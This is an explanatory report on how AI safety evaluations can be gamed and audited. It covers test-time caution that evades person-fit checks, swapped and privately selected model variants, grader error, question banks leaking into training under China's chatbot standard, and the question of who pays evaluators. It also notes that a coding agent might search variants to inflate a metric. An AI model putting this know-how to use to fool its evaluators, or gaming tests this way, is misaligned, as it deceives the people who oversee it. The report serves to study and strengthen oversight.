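Caution across the whole test usually goes undetected because it makes the model look like a different, stricter one. The extra refusals raise the estimate of θ, so l_z compares the replies with what a strict model would do. In the experiment, the median rise was 1.69 units. In the five-prompt example, a rise of that size would raise the chances of refusal to 98%, 96%, 89%, 78% and 70%. The model would refuse about 4.3 of the five requests on average instead of 3, but it would still be most likely to comply with the hardest ones, so the order would not look odd.

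*Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* explains that l_z has a similar weakness in human tests. It is most sensitive to random answers and less sensitive to "straightlining", where someone gives the same answer to every question. A model that refuses everything does much the same. The incentive prompt was easier to detect than the other two, perhaps because models followed it unevenly, but the experiment did not test this.

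To catch uniform caution, an evaluator needs an earlier measurement of the same model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated ability (θ) again from 40 prompts and flagged a model if the new estimate differed from the earlier one by more than the error of so short a test could explain. This caught 84% of the runs with uniform caution. It would work poorly for selective caution, which moved θ by only about 0.2 to 0.4 units. Using both checks caught 94% to 97% of runs of every type. However, an honest model then has two chances of being flagged, so the false-flag rate may exceed 10%.

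The earlier measurement has to come from ordinary use, because a provider that adds the same cautious prompt to every official test will get consistent results. An evaluator could send the test prompts through a normal customer account, and short tests make this affordable. For three of the benchmarks, choosing ten prompts one at a time based on the model's previous replies estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than choosing ten at random.

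### Recognising a swapped model

A provider could also submit a stricter model for testing and sell another under the same name. Comparing the models' abilities will often reveal the swap. A 40-prompt test could distinguish 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. The other 41 pairs were too similar in ability for this test, but the two models in each pair still had different results on a median of 1,052 of the roughly 5,000 prompts.

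An evaluator can use these individual differences to identify a model. The evaluator records the model's results on a fixed set of prompts, runs the same prompts later through the public service, and counts how many results changed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this with 500 prompts on 16 services that offered 14 distinct models, and correctly identified 13 of the 14. Two catalogue entries matched each other more closely than either matched its own earlier run, which suggests that both led to the same model.

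A fingerprint must allow for ordinary variation between runs, which depends partly on the grader. When a trained classifier graded the replies, a typical service's result changed between runs on 2.8% of prompts. With a grader that measures how similar the wording is to reference answers, the figure was 25%, because small changes in wording can push a reply across the threshold.

The method can also detect later changes. One service gave different results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA prompts after two months, compared with about 2% expected by chance. Providers update models, compress them to save money and move them to other hardware, often without changing the name, so such a change does not show bad faith.

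### What a flag can prove

Wrongly flagging 10% of normal models is a serious weakness if most providers are honest. Suppose evaluators check 1,000 systems, 20 of which use selective caution. At the pooled detection rate of about 93%, the check flags 19 of the 20, but it also flags 98 of the 980 honest systems, so only about one flag in six is correct. Most flags would be correct only if at least one provider in ten were cheating. A lower cutoff would wrongly flag fewer honest providers but miss more dishonest ones.

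Repeating the same test would not clear an honest provider, because an unusual model will usually produce the same unusual pattern again. *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* lists guessing, cheating and a different approach to the questions among the reasons for odd patterns in human exams. Models can also produce odd patterns for innocent reasons. If a developer finds that its model is weak in one category of harm and trains it to refuse those requests, the pattern will be almost the same as if a provider had made the model more cautious in that category just for the test.

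In the HELM Safety audit, Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal ability, but the two groups still differed on 13 HarmBench prompts. Nearly all of these differences disappeared when the researchers scored direct, contextual and copyright requests separately. A check that assumes a single ability may therefore flag a model for having its developer's typical mix of strengths. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reduced this risk by using only direct requests, and they chose a 10% rate based on how many normal models they were willing to re-examine. A flag is best treated as a reason to compare the tested system with the public one.

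The detection rates also come from models following a written instruction. Training could produce caution that varies more subtly from one request to the next. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their experiments do not cover a model trained to evade the checks. The results are still relevant to simple attempts to game a grader, because a system prompt costs a provider less than training.

If the difficulty of each prompt is public, a provider that knows the check can calculate l_z for its own system before the official test and adjust the setup until the pattern looks normal, or simply apply the caution uniformly. Formal proofs about audits address how much an evaluator can still guarantee in that situation. In this experiment, uniform caution got past l_z in about two-thirds of runs without this preparation, so the evaluator would have had to rely on earlier results or on replies from the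 public product.

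## Choosing which model is tested and which score is published

Comparing a tested system with the public one can expose a substitution. In April 2025, such a comparison showed that the version of Llama 4 Maverick Meta had submitted to a popular leaderboard differed from the one it released. The leaderboard ranks chatbots by people's votes on the quality of their replies, so the incident didn't involve safety scores or an automated grader.

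### The Llama 4 incident

On LMArena's Chatbot Arena website, visitors ask a question, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Meta's Llama 4 announcement, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gave a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the newsletter article *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

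People who downloaded Maverick got a different version. On 8 April LMArena issued a statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. LMArena wrote that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena released more than 2,000 head-to-head results, promised to add the public version to the site, and said it was updating its policies.

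The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the public version ranked 32nd by 12 April. The difference was probably smaller than the 30-place drop suggests, because models' scores were often so close that a few points could move a model several places.

Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* relays that answer and adds, in Meta's favour, that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised versions and that the name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental". But nothing on the leaderboard indicated that the result did not apply to the model readers could download. Neowin reported that a Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its scores. The incident therefore shows that the tested and released versions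 differed, but not that Meta intended to mislead.

A similar mismatch in a safety test would be harder to notice. The news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Chatbot Arena's users were puzzled because they had tried Maverick and did not find it that good. But few customers send a chatbot enough harmful requests to notice that it complies more often than its score implies.

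### Private tests of many variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined how Chatbot Arena treats providers before a release. Some of the researchers had submitted their own model, Aya Expanse, and noticed that the site showed it to voters less often than proprietary models. When they asked about this in November 2024, they learned that some providers were privately testing several variants at once, according to a passage that Willison quotes. The researchers therefore had a stake in the question, since they felt disadvantaged.

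"The Leaderboard Illusion" sampled Chatbot Arena's comparisons and found as many as 27 private Meta models in a single month before the Llama 4 release. Providers did not have to publish every result and could retract scores they disliked. The count covers only the main leaderboard, not the separate ones for images and code. It does not show how Meta chose among the 27, and some may have been different products rather than attempts at the same one.

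The study also estimated, by simulation, that a provider could gain about 100 rating points by testing 20 variants and keeping only the best result. LMArena's defenders dispute this figure. The arithmetic of picking the best of several scores helps to judge the dispute, and it also applies to safety scores.

### Why the best of several scores is too good

Any measured score is the true value plus some random error. If a provider tests several equally good variants, the one with the best score is usually the one with the luckiest error. Suppose k variants share the same true value and their errors are independent and follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ. Then

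expected best score = true value + σ · m(k)

where m(k) is the average of the largest of k draws from a standard normal curve. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. For a measured share of harmful replies, where lower is better, the provider subtracts σ · m(k) instead.

A provider might have ten model variants that each give harmful replies to exactly 10% of requests. It tests each variant on a fresh set of 400 requests, using a grader that makes no mistakes. The standard error of each measured share is √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or 1.5 percentage points. On average, the lowest of the ten measured shares will be 1.54 standard errors below the true 10%, or about 7.7%. The provider could publish that number without changing any replies or verdicts.

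The usual 95% margin, ±2.9 points here, assumes the provider ran one test. The last column below gives the chance that the lowest score is too low for its margin to include the true 10%.

| Variants tested | Average lowest score | Chance that the margin misses the true value on the favourable side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 9.2% | 5% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 12% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 22% |
| 20 | 7.2% | 40% |
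| 50 | 6.6% | 72% |

Larger tests reduce the problem. With 10,000 requests per variant, the best of ten would look only about half a point too safe. It also shrinks if all the variants answer the same requests, because an easy set then raises every variant's score instead of favoring one. If half of the error variance is shared, the average gain falls from 2.3 points to 1.6.

In practice, variants also differ in how safe they are, so picking the best score partly selects for a safer model. Suppose the true harmful shares vary between variants with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same as the measurement error. The best of ten would then score about 6.7% on average and have a true share of about 8.4%. The provider would report about twice the improvement it had made. If it released a variant other than the best-scoring one, customers would not get the real improvement.

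### The dispute over the 100 points

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply to the study, objects that the study's simulation drew scores from a normal curve, so the assumed spread determined the answer. The simulation did not use the Bradley–Terry model, the statistical method that turns Chatbot Arena's votes into ratings. The reply's own simulation of identical submissions found negligible differences even with 50 variants, and the reply puts the effect at about a tenth of the size the study claimed.

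The formula above gives a similar answer for identical variants. A gain of 100 points from 20 variants would require a standard deviation of about 54 points. But a rating based on 2,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of roughly 8 points, so the best of 20 identical variants would gain only about 15. The reply is less convincing when the variants differ. Voters may prefer a version tuned for conversation by a wide margin, and collecting more votes would not remove that advantage.

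LMArena said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it would state explicitly that every provider may test several variants before release. It also argued that selection bias "vanishes rapidly" because new votes keep arriving, which is plausible for bias caused by luck. LMArena used to announce models tested before release once they had 2,000 votes, counting from the start of testing. If 6,000 more votes follow, the original votes make up a quarter of the total, and about a quarter of that bias remains.

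New votes do not update a published safety score, so any luck in it remains unless someone runs the test again. The Decoder also quotes LMArena's more general defence, that private testing is positive if it helps models match the preferences of millions of people. This does not transfer well to safety scores either, because Chatbot Arena is meant to measure voters' preferences, whereas a provider that tests variants against a safety grader may only be learning what the grader misses.

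### Choosing among honestly trained models

Selection is also hard for an auditor to detect. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, studied this with models that make predictions from tables of data, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. Many such models are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individual people. A developer can therefore look for one that gives a convenient answer without paying for it in accuracy. The permitted models are those whose error L on held-out data is close to the reference model's error L*:

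L(f) ≤ (1 + ε) · L*

With ε = 1%, a model qualifies if its error is at most 1% higher than the reference model's.

In what Chou and colleagues call hard manipulation, the developer edits the weights of a trained model. Many models compute their output from a weighted sum of internal features, θ · φ(x), where φ(x) describes the case and θ holds the weights. To change one person's result, the developer adds a vector d to θ such that d · φ is large for that person and zero for everyone else in the test data. Chou and colleagues prove that this is possible when no case's features can be built by combining the features of the others. A large enough model usually meets this condition. On four datasets about credit, income and re-arrest, they could reverse any individual decision in the validation data except one while staying within the 1% limit.

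In soft manipulation, the developer trains many models using ordinary choices about data cleaning, method and random seed, then keeps the one that gives the answer it wants, without editing anything. Chou and colleagues trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models per dataset. Within the 1% limit, they could find a model that reversed the decision for each of 4.6% to 48.5% of people, depending on the dataset. Requiring good results on several performance measures lowered this range to 3.4% to 35.0%. The model could differ from person to person, so no single model reversed all of those decisions.

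Their wildfire experiment is a closer comparison, because a safety score is an average over many replies. Chou and colleagues estimated what fraction of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California is due to climate change. The reference model's estimate was 0.32. Of 3,200 candidates, those within the 1% limit gave estimates from −0.11 to 0.48, and −0.11 would mean that climate change had slightly reduced the risk. The additional performance checks narrowed the range to between 0.01 and 0.32. However, this estimate is unusually easy to change, because it relies on predictions for a pre-industrial climate, which nobody can check. People can read a model's replies to a safety test, so the size of the effect may be quite different there.

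Their analysis of audits is easier to apply here. The table shows which kinds of manipulation they judge an auditor with increasing levels of access could identify.

| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Selected model |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| Also the ability to query the model | Passes | Passes |
| Also the training data and code | Caught | Passes |
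| Also a plan registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

An auditor who reruns the code for an edited model gets the unedited one, which reveals the edit. Rerunning the code for a selected model reproduces exactly the model the developer submitted, because the developer trained it honestly. The discarded candidates are the evidence of selection, and the developer can leave them out of its files or vaguely describe the process as "model search". The analysis assumes that developers want to avoid being caught in an outright lie, since a developer willing to invent results would not need to edit or select models.

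Retesting a language model gives only weak evidence that the provider selected it for its score. In the example with ten equally safe variants, the selected variant would average 7.7% in the first test and 10% in a second test of the same size. This 2.3-point difference is barely larger than its standard error of 2.1 points, so an honest provider could easily see the same change by chance.

Selection does not require bad intentions either. Chou and colleagues point out that a coding agent told only to improve a metric might search through variants in this way without its developer noticing.

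### Registering the plan in advance

Advance registration means committing to a plan before seeing any results, ideally by giving a copy to someone outside the company. It is established practice in drug trials. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards on statistical models, and 11 court rulings, and found no setting that required it. Some researchers had registered their studies voluntarily.

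For a safety score, the plan would have to specify the model version, its system prompt and filters, the test, the grader, the number of variants and the rule for choosing which result to publish. Without that rule, a provider could register a search over 50 variants, publish the best score and still have followed its plan.

Registration cannot stop a provider from privately testing every variant on public questions and registering only the one that scores best. A registered plan is more informative when the evaluator supplies held-out prompts, since the provider then has to commit to a variant before it can learn how that variant will score.

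Commercial models also change too often for one plan to cover them. Chou and colleagues suggest that firms keep dated versions of deployed models, so that people can settle disputes using the version that was running at the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports that, on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.5 Instant originally gave safe replies 91.3% of the time, then 95.9% after an update in May and 96.7% after another in June. Dates matter here because the failure rate fell by more than half while the main product name stayed the same.

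### How developers report their own scores

Developers publish most of their safety results in system cards. OpenAI used different setups for different tests of GPT-6 Astra in its September 2026 card.

| Test | Where the prompts come from | Safeguards outside the model | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging conversations | Difficult cases from real use | Off | Reply and actions do not break OpenAI's policies |
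| Fixed jailbreaks | AI attackers told to break earlier GPT models | Off | Model refuses unsafe help |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks | Adaptive attackers from internal red-teaming | Off | No unsafe help in any of n attempts |
| Users under 18 | Difficult cases, many from real use | Protections for minors on | Reply meets the standards for teenagers |

OpenAI ran these tests itself, applied its own policies and assembled the prompts, so the prompts were not held out from the provider. The card's chapter on model safety does not describe the grader or report how often it agrees with people, so readers cannot correct the scores for missed harm and false alarms.

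OpenAI switched off its production classifiers for three of the four tests to measure the model's underlying behaviour. Users of the full product therefore have more protection than those scores reflect, which is the opposite of adding safeguards only for a test. The chapter does not state whether the tests used a system prompt, whereas Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 gives scores with and without one.

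Both the challenging conversations and the fixed jailbreaks target weaknesses of OpenAI's earlier models, which also biases comparisons in favour of newer ones. For example, two equally safe models might each fail 1,000 of the same 10,000 requests. A developer then tests both on only the requests that the old model failed. If the old model fails them all again and the new model's failures are unrelated, the old model scores 0% and the new one about 90%. Real models tend to fail on similar requests, which makes the gap smaller, but the test still favours the new model.

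This affects how to interpret large improvements such as Astra's 91.5% against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol on cybersecurity jailbreaks. OpenAI acknowledges that, for this reason, it expected the older models to score lower on its fixed jailbreaks. Half of those prompts came from a held-out attacker, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned the attacks but does not remove the older models' disadvantage.

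OpenAI records some changes to its tests. Within a month of publishing the Astra card, it logged corrected scores on a health benchmark after a configuration mistake, and new versions of some alignment tests with additional results for Astra. Because graders and datasets change between cards, OpenAI also publishes new results for older models alongside those for the new model. This is much better than comparing scores across cards, although the older models may have changed since their launch.

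### One model, two refusal rates

A model's safety score can depend heavily on the configuration tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of OpenAI's next flagship that shared an underlying model but had different safeguards. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, asked the variants for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. With OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off, the first variant refused 2.1% of the requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused 100% with the classifiers still off. With the full production safeguards, every variant refused 100%.

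A reader who saw only the final results would not know that the first variant had depended almost entirely on the classifiers. SecureBio published both figures, and considers refusals by the model itself an important second layer because people can get around classifiers or be given access to the model without them. The model did not give dangerous help in all of the cases outside the 2.1%. In some, it replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and carried on, though SecureBio warns that such help could still transfer to harmful sequences.

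Fixing a fault that a test has revealed is ordinary and useful, but a better score on the same benchmark does not by itself show whether the fix also works on other requests. The same caution applies to a broader change that OpenAI made. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported adjusting both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse, and he praises the company for reporting this plainly. If a developer tests and adjusts a model several times on one benchmark and publishes only the last score, that score will be somewhat too good even if each adjustment was made in good faith.

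### Why developers grade their own models

Developers have practical reasons to do this work themselves. OpenAI says the results on its *Safety evaluations hub* are one part of its internal decisions about model safety, so it needs them before it releases a model. Time is often short. SecureBio first received GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release and the updated configurations 11 days before. OpenAI also wants tests that reflect its own policies and its models' current weaknesses. Many of the prompts come from real conversations, which a company may be unable to share without exposing its users.

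These are good reasons for a developer to run its own tests, but they do not explain leaving out the grader's error rates or the number of variants tried. A developer could publish both without revealing any prompts.

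## China's national test for chatbots

Chinese developers also test their own chatbots, but the state sets the pass marks in standard GB/T 45654-2025. The standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. About 40 organisations drafted it, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies whose models it covers.

The standard applies to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public. It mainly targets services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities", which in practice seems to cover most public chatbots. Rules from 2023 require providers of these services to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and the standard supports that filing.

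*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) classes the standard as recommended. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer, explains in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a guide to the 2024 draft, that such standards are not legally binding. But the CAC can hold up a filing until it is satisfied with the model, and *Boiling the Frog* (2026) describes meeting the standard as an obligation. By November 2025, 611 services had completed the filing, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an article from CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava.

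### What counts as an unacceptable reply

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A reply is acceptable if it contains none of them.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | 20 |
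| Rights of others | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, privacy | 20 |
| Needs of specific services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless content in fields such as medicine | 20 |

The test therefore combines political censorship with issues that developers elsewhere also call safety. A reply that harms the national image and a reply that endangers someone's health each count as one failure, so the total does not show which kind a model tends to produce. The list has no separate entry for malware or biological weapons. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, based this standard on its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document that had at least told providers to watch for both.

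The pass mark applies to all the questions together, so a model's result depends on the mix of questions. The eight risks in the first group must have at least 400 questions between them, which is a fifth of the smallest permitted bank of 2,000. In a bank of that size with 400 such questions, a model could give unacceptable replies to 40% of the questions in the first group and 2% of the rest, and still score 90.4%, just above the pass mark. In a bank of 10,000 questions, the same 400 would make up only 4%, and a model could fail them all and still pass.

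### Four measurements

| What the test measures | Minimum sample | Who or what marks the replies | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content | 1,000 of at least 2,000 questions | People | At least 90% acceptable |
| Acceptable content | 1,000 from the same bank | Keywords or classification models | At least 90% acceptable |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | 300 of at least 500 | People | At least 95% refused |
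| Refusal of questions the model should answer | 300 of at least 500 | People | At most 5% refused |

A model that refused everything would pass the first three measurements but fail the last. The questions it should answer are deliberately close to sensitive subjects and cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender and health.

The two refusal marks are hard to meet together. A model that exactly meets both has a d′ (a measure of how well it tells the two kinds of question apart) of about 3.3, whereas Gupta and Tanwisuth measured an average of about 2.4 on other questions. A cautious system prompt would do little to close that gap, but choosing questions that are easier to tell apart could close it.

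The automated check is the part of the test most exposed to grader error. The standard sets no limit on how much harmful content a classification model may miss, and providers are expected to use such models both to filter training data and to assess replies. A provider could therefore use the same model for both.

An experiment with a similar set of questions shows why the human check matters. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, had three legal experts label replies to 249 questions. The published rates imply that a majority of the experts found 22 replies unacceptable, and that a single AI grader caught 13 of those and wrongly flagged 5 others. At those error rates, a model that gave unacceptable replies to 12% of questions would pass the automated check with a score of about 91% but fail an accurate human check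 with 88%.

The combined vote of three graders that had learned from expert corrections caught 21 of the 22. The experts agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.61), so people's verdicts on borderline replies will vary too. The standard does not require the people who mark the replies to be independent of the provider.

The standard defines a model's content as its raw output, so a filter that acts afterwards should not improve the score. The standard has no rule on system prompts.

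### Who writes the questions

The State Administration for Market Regulation does not supply official questions with the standard. The standard's requirements apply to providers, and building the question banks counts as preparation for the assessment. The 2024 technical document allowed providers to assess themselves or hire an agency. Bit Wise reported that essentially no company had hired one, and that developers ran the tests themselves and submitted their questions to the authorities. CEIAS also thinks companies most likely write the harmless questions, which are not public.

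Providers must update the question banks at least once a month, but the standard doesn't specify how many questions they have to change, so replacing a single question would satisfy the wording.

No rule keeps test questions out of training either. The standard suggests improving a model by, for example, building a bank of questions that draw risky replies, using it to optimise the model, and then retesting. Assessors look for records of such work as evidence of compliance. The formal test uses a bank with a different name, but the standard does not require the two banks to contain different questions.

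Overlap between the two banks could raise the score considerably. Suppose half of the questions a model should refuse appeared in its training, and it refuses all of those. It then needs to refuse only 90% of the new ones to average 95%. If three-quarters appeared in training, refusing 80% of the new ones would be enough.

### Passing by luck

A model can also pass a fixed threshold by chance. To reach 95% on 300 questions, it must refuse at least 285. If it truly refuses 93% of such questions and each reply is independent, its chance of passing is

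P = Σ C(300, k) · 0.93ᵏ · 0.07³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 285 to 300

C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions the model refuses. The sum is 10.26%, so a model whose refusal rate is two percentage points too low still passes about one attempt in ten. Larger samples make this much less likely.

| True refusal rate | Chance of passing with 300 questions | With 600 | With 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
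| 93% | 10.26% | 2.85% | 0.59% |
| 95% | 57% | 55% | 54% |
| 97% | 98% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

The standard requires at least 300 questions, but the provider can choose to ask more. A provider whose model is slightly inadequate has the best chance of passing with 300, while one with a good model improves its chances by asking more. The standard also does not limit the number of attempts. With five attempts, each using fresh questions, the 93% model would have a 42% chance of passing at least once.

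These figures assume that the questions are drawn from a very large bank. If the bank has only 500 questions and the model refuses exactly 465 of them, a random sample of 300 will contain enough refusals about 3% of the time. Luck also matters less in the check of acceptable content, because the sample is larger. A model with a true score of 88% would pass the human check of 1,000 replies about 3% of the time.

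A model that exactly meets the threshold fails more than two times in five, as the second row of the table shows, so even honest companies have a reason to aim higher. The Chinese technology company NetEase, which sells help with content rules, advises developers to demonstrate a refusal rate of at least 97%. Bit Wise gives a different reason for this advice, saying that provincial CAC offices often demand higher scores than the standard does.

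### The regulator's own questions

Regulators also test a model after its provider has tested it. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, describes the filing process based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. Companies created accounts through which provincial regulators, or possibly agencies working for them, could question the model before its release. If the regulators were not satisfied, the company adjusted its model and tried again. Euronews (2024) reported that one company told the Financial Times its model had failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed after some guesswork and adjustment.

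These checks could serve the same purpose as held-out prompts, provided companies do not know the questions. They would also limit the tricks described above, because a model that had learned only its developer's questions would probably do badly on the regulator's. It is hard to tell how well the checks work, because the CAC publishes successful filings but not failed ones and has released no official account of what it asks. The lawyers also contradicted one another on some points and described a procedure that kept changing.

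### Agencies that prepare companies for the test

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that a cottage industry of specialised agencies had emerged to help with preparing for the test. People familiar with the matter compared the agencies' work to coaching for the SAT, the American university entrance exam, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025). That article wrongly applies the 95% refusal mark to all 2,000 questions. In the standard, the mark covers only the separate bank of questions that a model should refuse.

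The number of questions required gives companies a reason to pay for help. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes an earlier Wall Street Journal report that put the 2024 requirement at 20,000 to 70,000 test questions. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, at least ten times the minimum in the standard. NetEase seems to offer roughly this kind of help, and a NetEase company helped draft the standard.

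The 9to5Mac article does not describe the agencies' methods. The agencies might write question banks, supply training data, prepare the paperwork or pass on questions that regulators have asked other clients. Only the last would clearly undermine the regulator's test.

### Real compliance or known questions

Preparing a model for the test may achieve the rule's purpose. The state wants chatbots to decline certain questions, and a company that trains its model to decline them has complied, with or without an agency's help. But a company may instead fit the model to questions it already has, leaving it much less reliable when users ask about the same subjects in other words. The best way to distinguish these cases would be to compare the model's replies to its developer's question bank with its replies to new questions of equal difficulty. Outsiders can't do this while the banks are secret.

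Cui and colleagues come closest with an experiment on altered prompts. Most of their questions came from a bank published in 2024 by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, two of the standard's drafters. On the original questions, 97% of the Chinese models' replies were compliant. That share rose to 99% when the researchers added an instruction to adopt a dangerous persona, and fell to 91% when they also forbade the model to refuse. The other models' share fell from 89% to 75% and then to 61%.

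The Chinese models' behaviour was therefore fairly robust, although they achieved the 99% by refusing 98% of questions, up from 80%. However, the additions left the questions unchanged, and the question bank was public, so a model that had learned particular questions could still have recognised them. Five of the 11 foreign models, including models from the Claude and GPT series, also met the compliance threshold on the original questions. Their developers had presumably not prepared for a Chinese filing, which suggests that a good general model can meet the 90% mark without coaching.

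A question bank from a different source gave more mixed results. In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (February 2025), Zhang, Lei and colleagues tested models on questions that researchers at China Unicom, a state-owned telecom operator, had based on the same list of risks. DeepSeek-R1 refused 68% of the risky questions and DeepSeek-V3 refused 60%, far below the standard's 95% threshold. R1 refused 94% of questions about core values but only 32% of those about discrimination, which accounted for nearly all of its shortfall. Hardly any of the replies were harmful, so the models probably gave acceptable answers to many questions that the standard would not require them to refuse. Both models also predate the final standard.

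Political caution extends to questions that no company had seen. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) used 32 new prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, each paired with a matching prompt about a Western or other foreign case. For 29 of the pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the Chinese case but not the foreign one. This is a low bar because only one of several models had to do so, but learning fixed questions could not produce this pattern.

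The training may even carry over to questions about other countries. CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 replaced its answer with official Chinese positions about a third of the time, and DeepSeek V3.2 about a quarter of the time, even for questions about countries such as Estonia. On the ten worst topics, the average rate across all four models was 24% in English and 59% in Mandarin. Two of the models replaced their answers this way much less often in English. These rates are rough because Claude graded the replies and the hosting services may have added their own system prompts.

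For political subjects, the evidence favours real compliance over memorised questions, and none of these studies documents a company that passed by training its model on the test. The evidence for real compliance is weaker for other subjects and for longer conversations. Two older models in *CHiSafetyBench* (2024), the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, refused 72% and 77% of risky questions asked on their own, but only 28% and 27% of those that came with a conversation history. The share of harmful replies rose from below 1% to 14% and 17%. The standard does not require question banks to include such conversations, and Bit Wise points out that a model could meet the 2024 draft's pass marks and still comply when a user asks indirectly.

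The limit on refusing harmless questions is the easiest of the four marks to meet without the behaviour it is meant to ensure. A company that writes the questions can leave out the ones its model wrongly declines. The limit also counts only refusals. When CEIAS asked Kimi how Australia views the international order, the model replied with a statement of Chinese foreign policy, which did not answer the question but would not count as a refusal.

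## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Chinese developers mostly grade their own chatbots before the regulator reviews them. Hiring an outside evaluator doesn't necessarily make a score more trustworthy, because the developer usually chooses the evaluator, and an evaluator that wants more work has a reason to be lenient. The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in India.

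### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Each plant had been hiring and paying a private firm to do its audit. The researchers moved a random half of the plants to a different system to see whether this would make the audits more honest.

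Under the old system, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the readings they reported. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
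3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also made unannounced visits to some plants under the old system and found that 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%.

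Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. The result held when the researchers compared each firm's reports under one system with its reports under the other, so the new system did not simply attract more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. Those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit.

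The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat readings, for example, a plant could add a bribe to the auditor's fixed fee. Their cost estimates also suggest that the accuracy bonus was not enough by itself. Doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the gap between the highest and lowest pay was 17,500 rupees. Auditors may also have been motivated by fear of losing future work or an official licence.

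### What carries over to AI tests

The conflict of interest in Gujarat's plant audits carries over most directly to AI evaluation. A developer that can choose its evaluator can pick a lenient one, as the plants did with their auditors. Gujarat already had strict rules on paper. The regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors filed false reports anyway, so a code of conduct for AI evaluators may achieve little unless someone checks their work.

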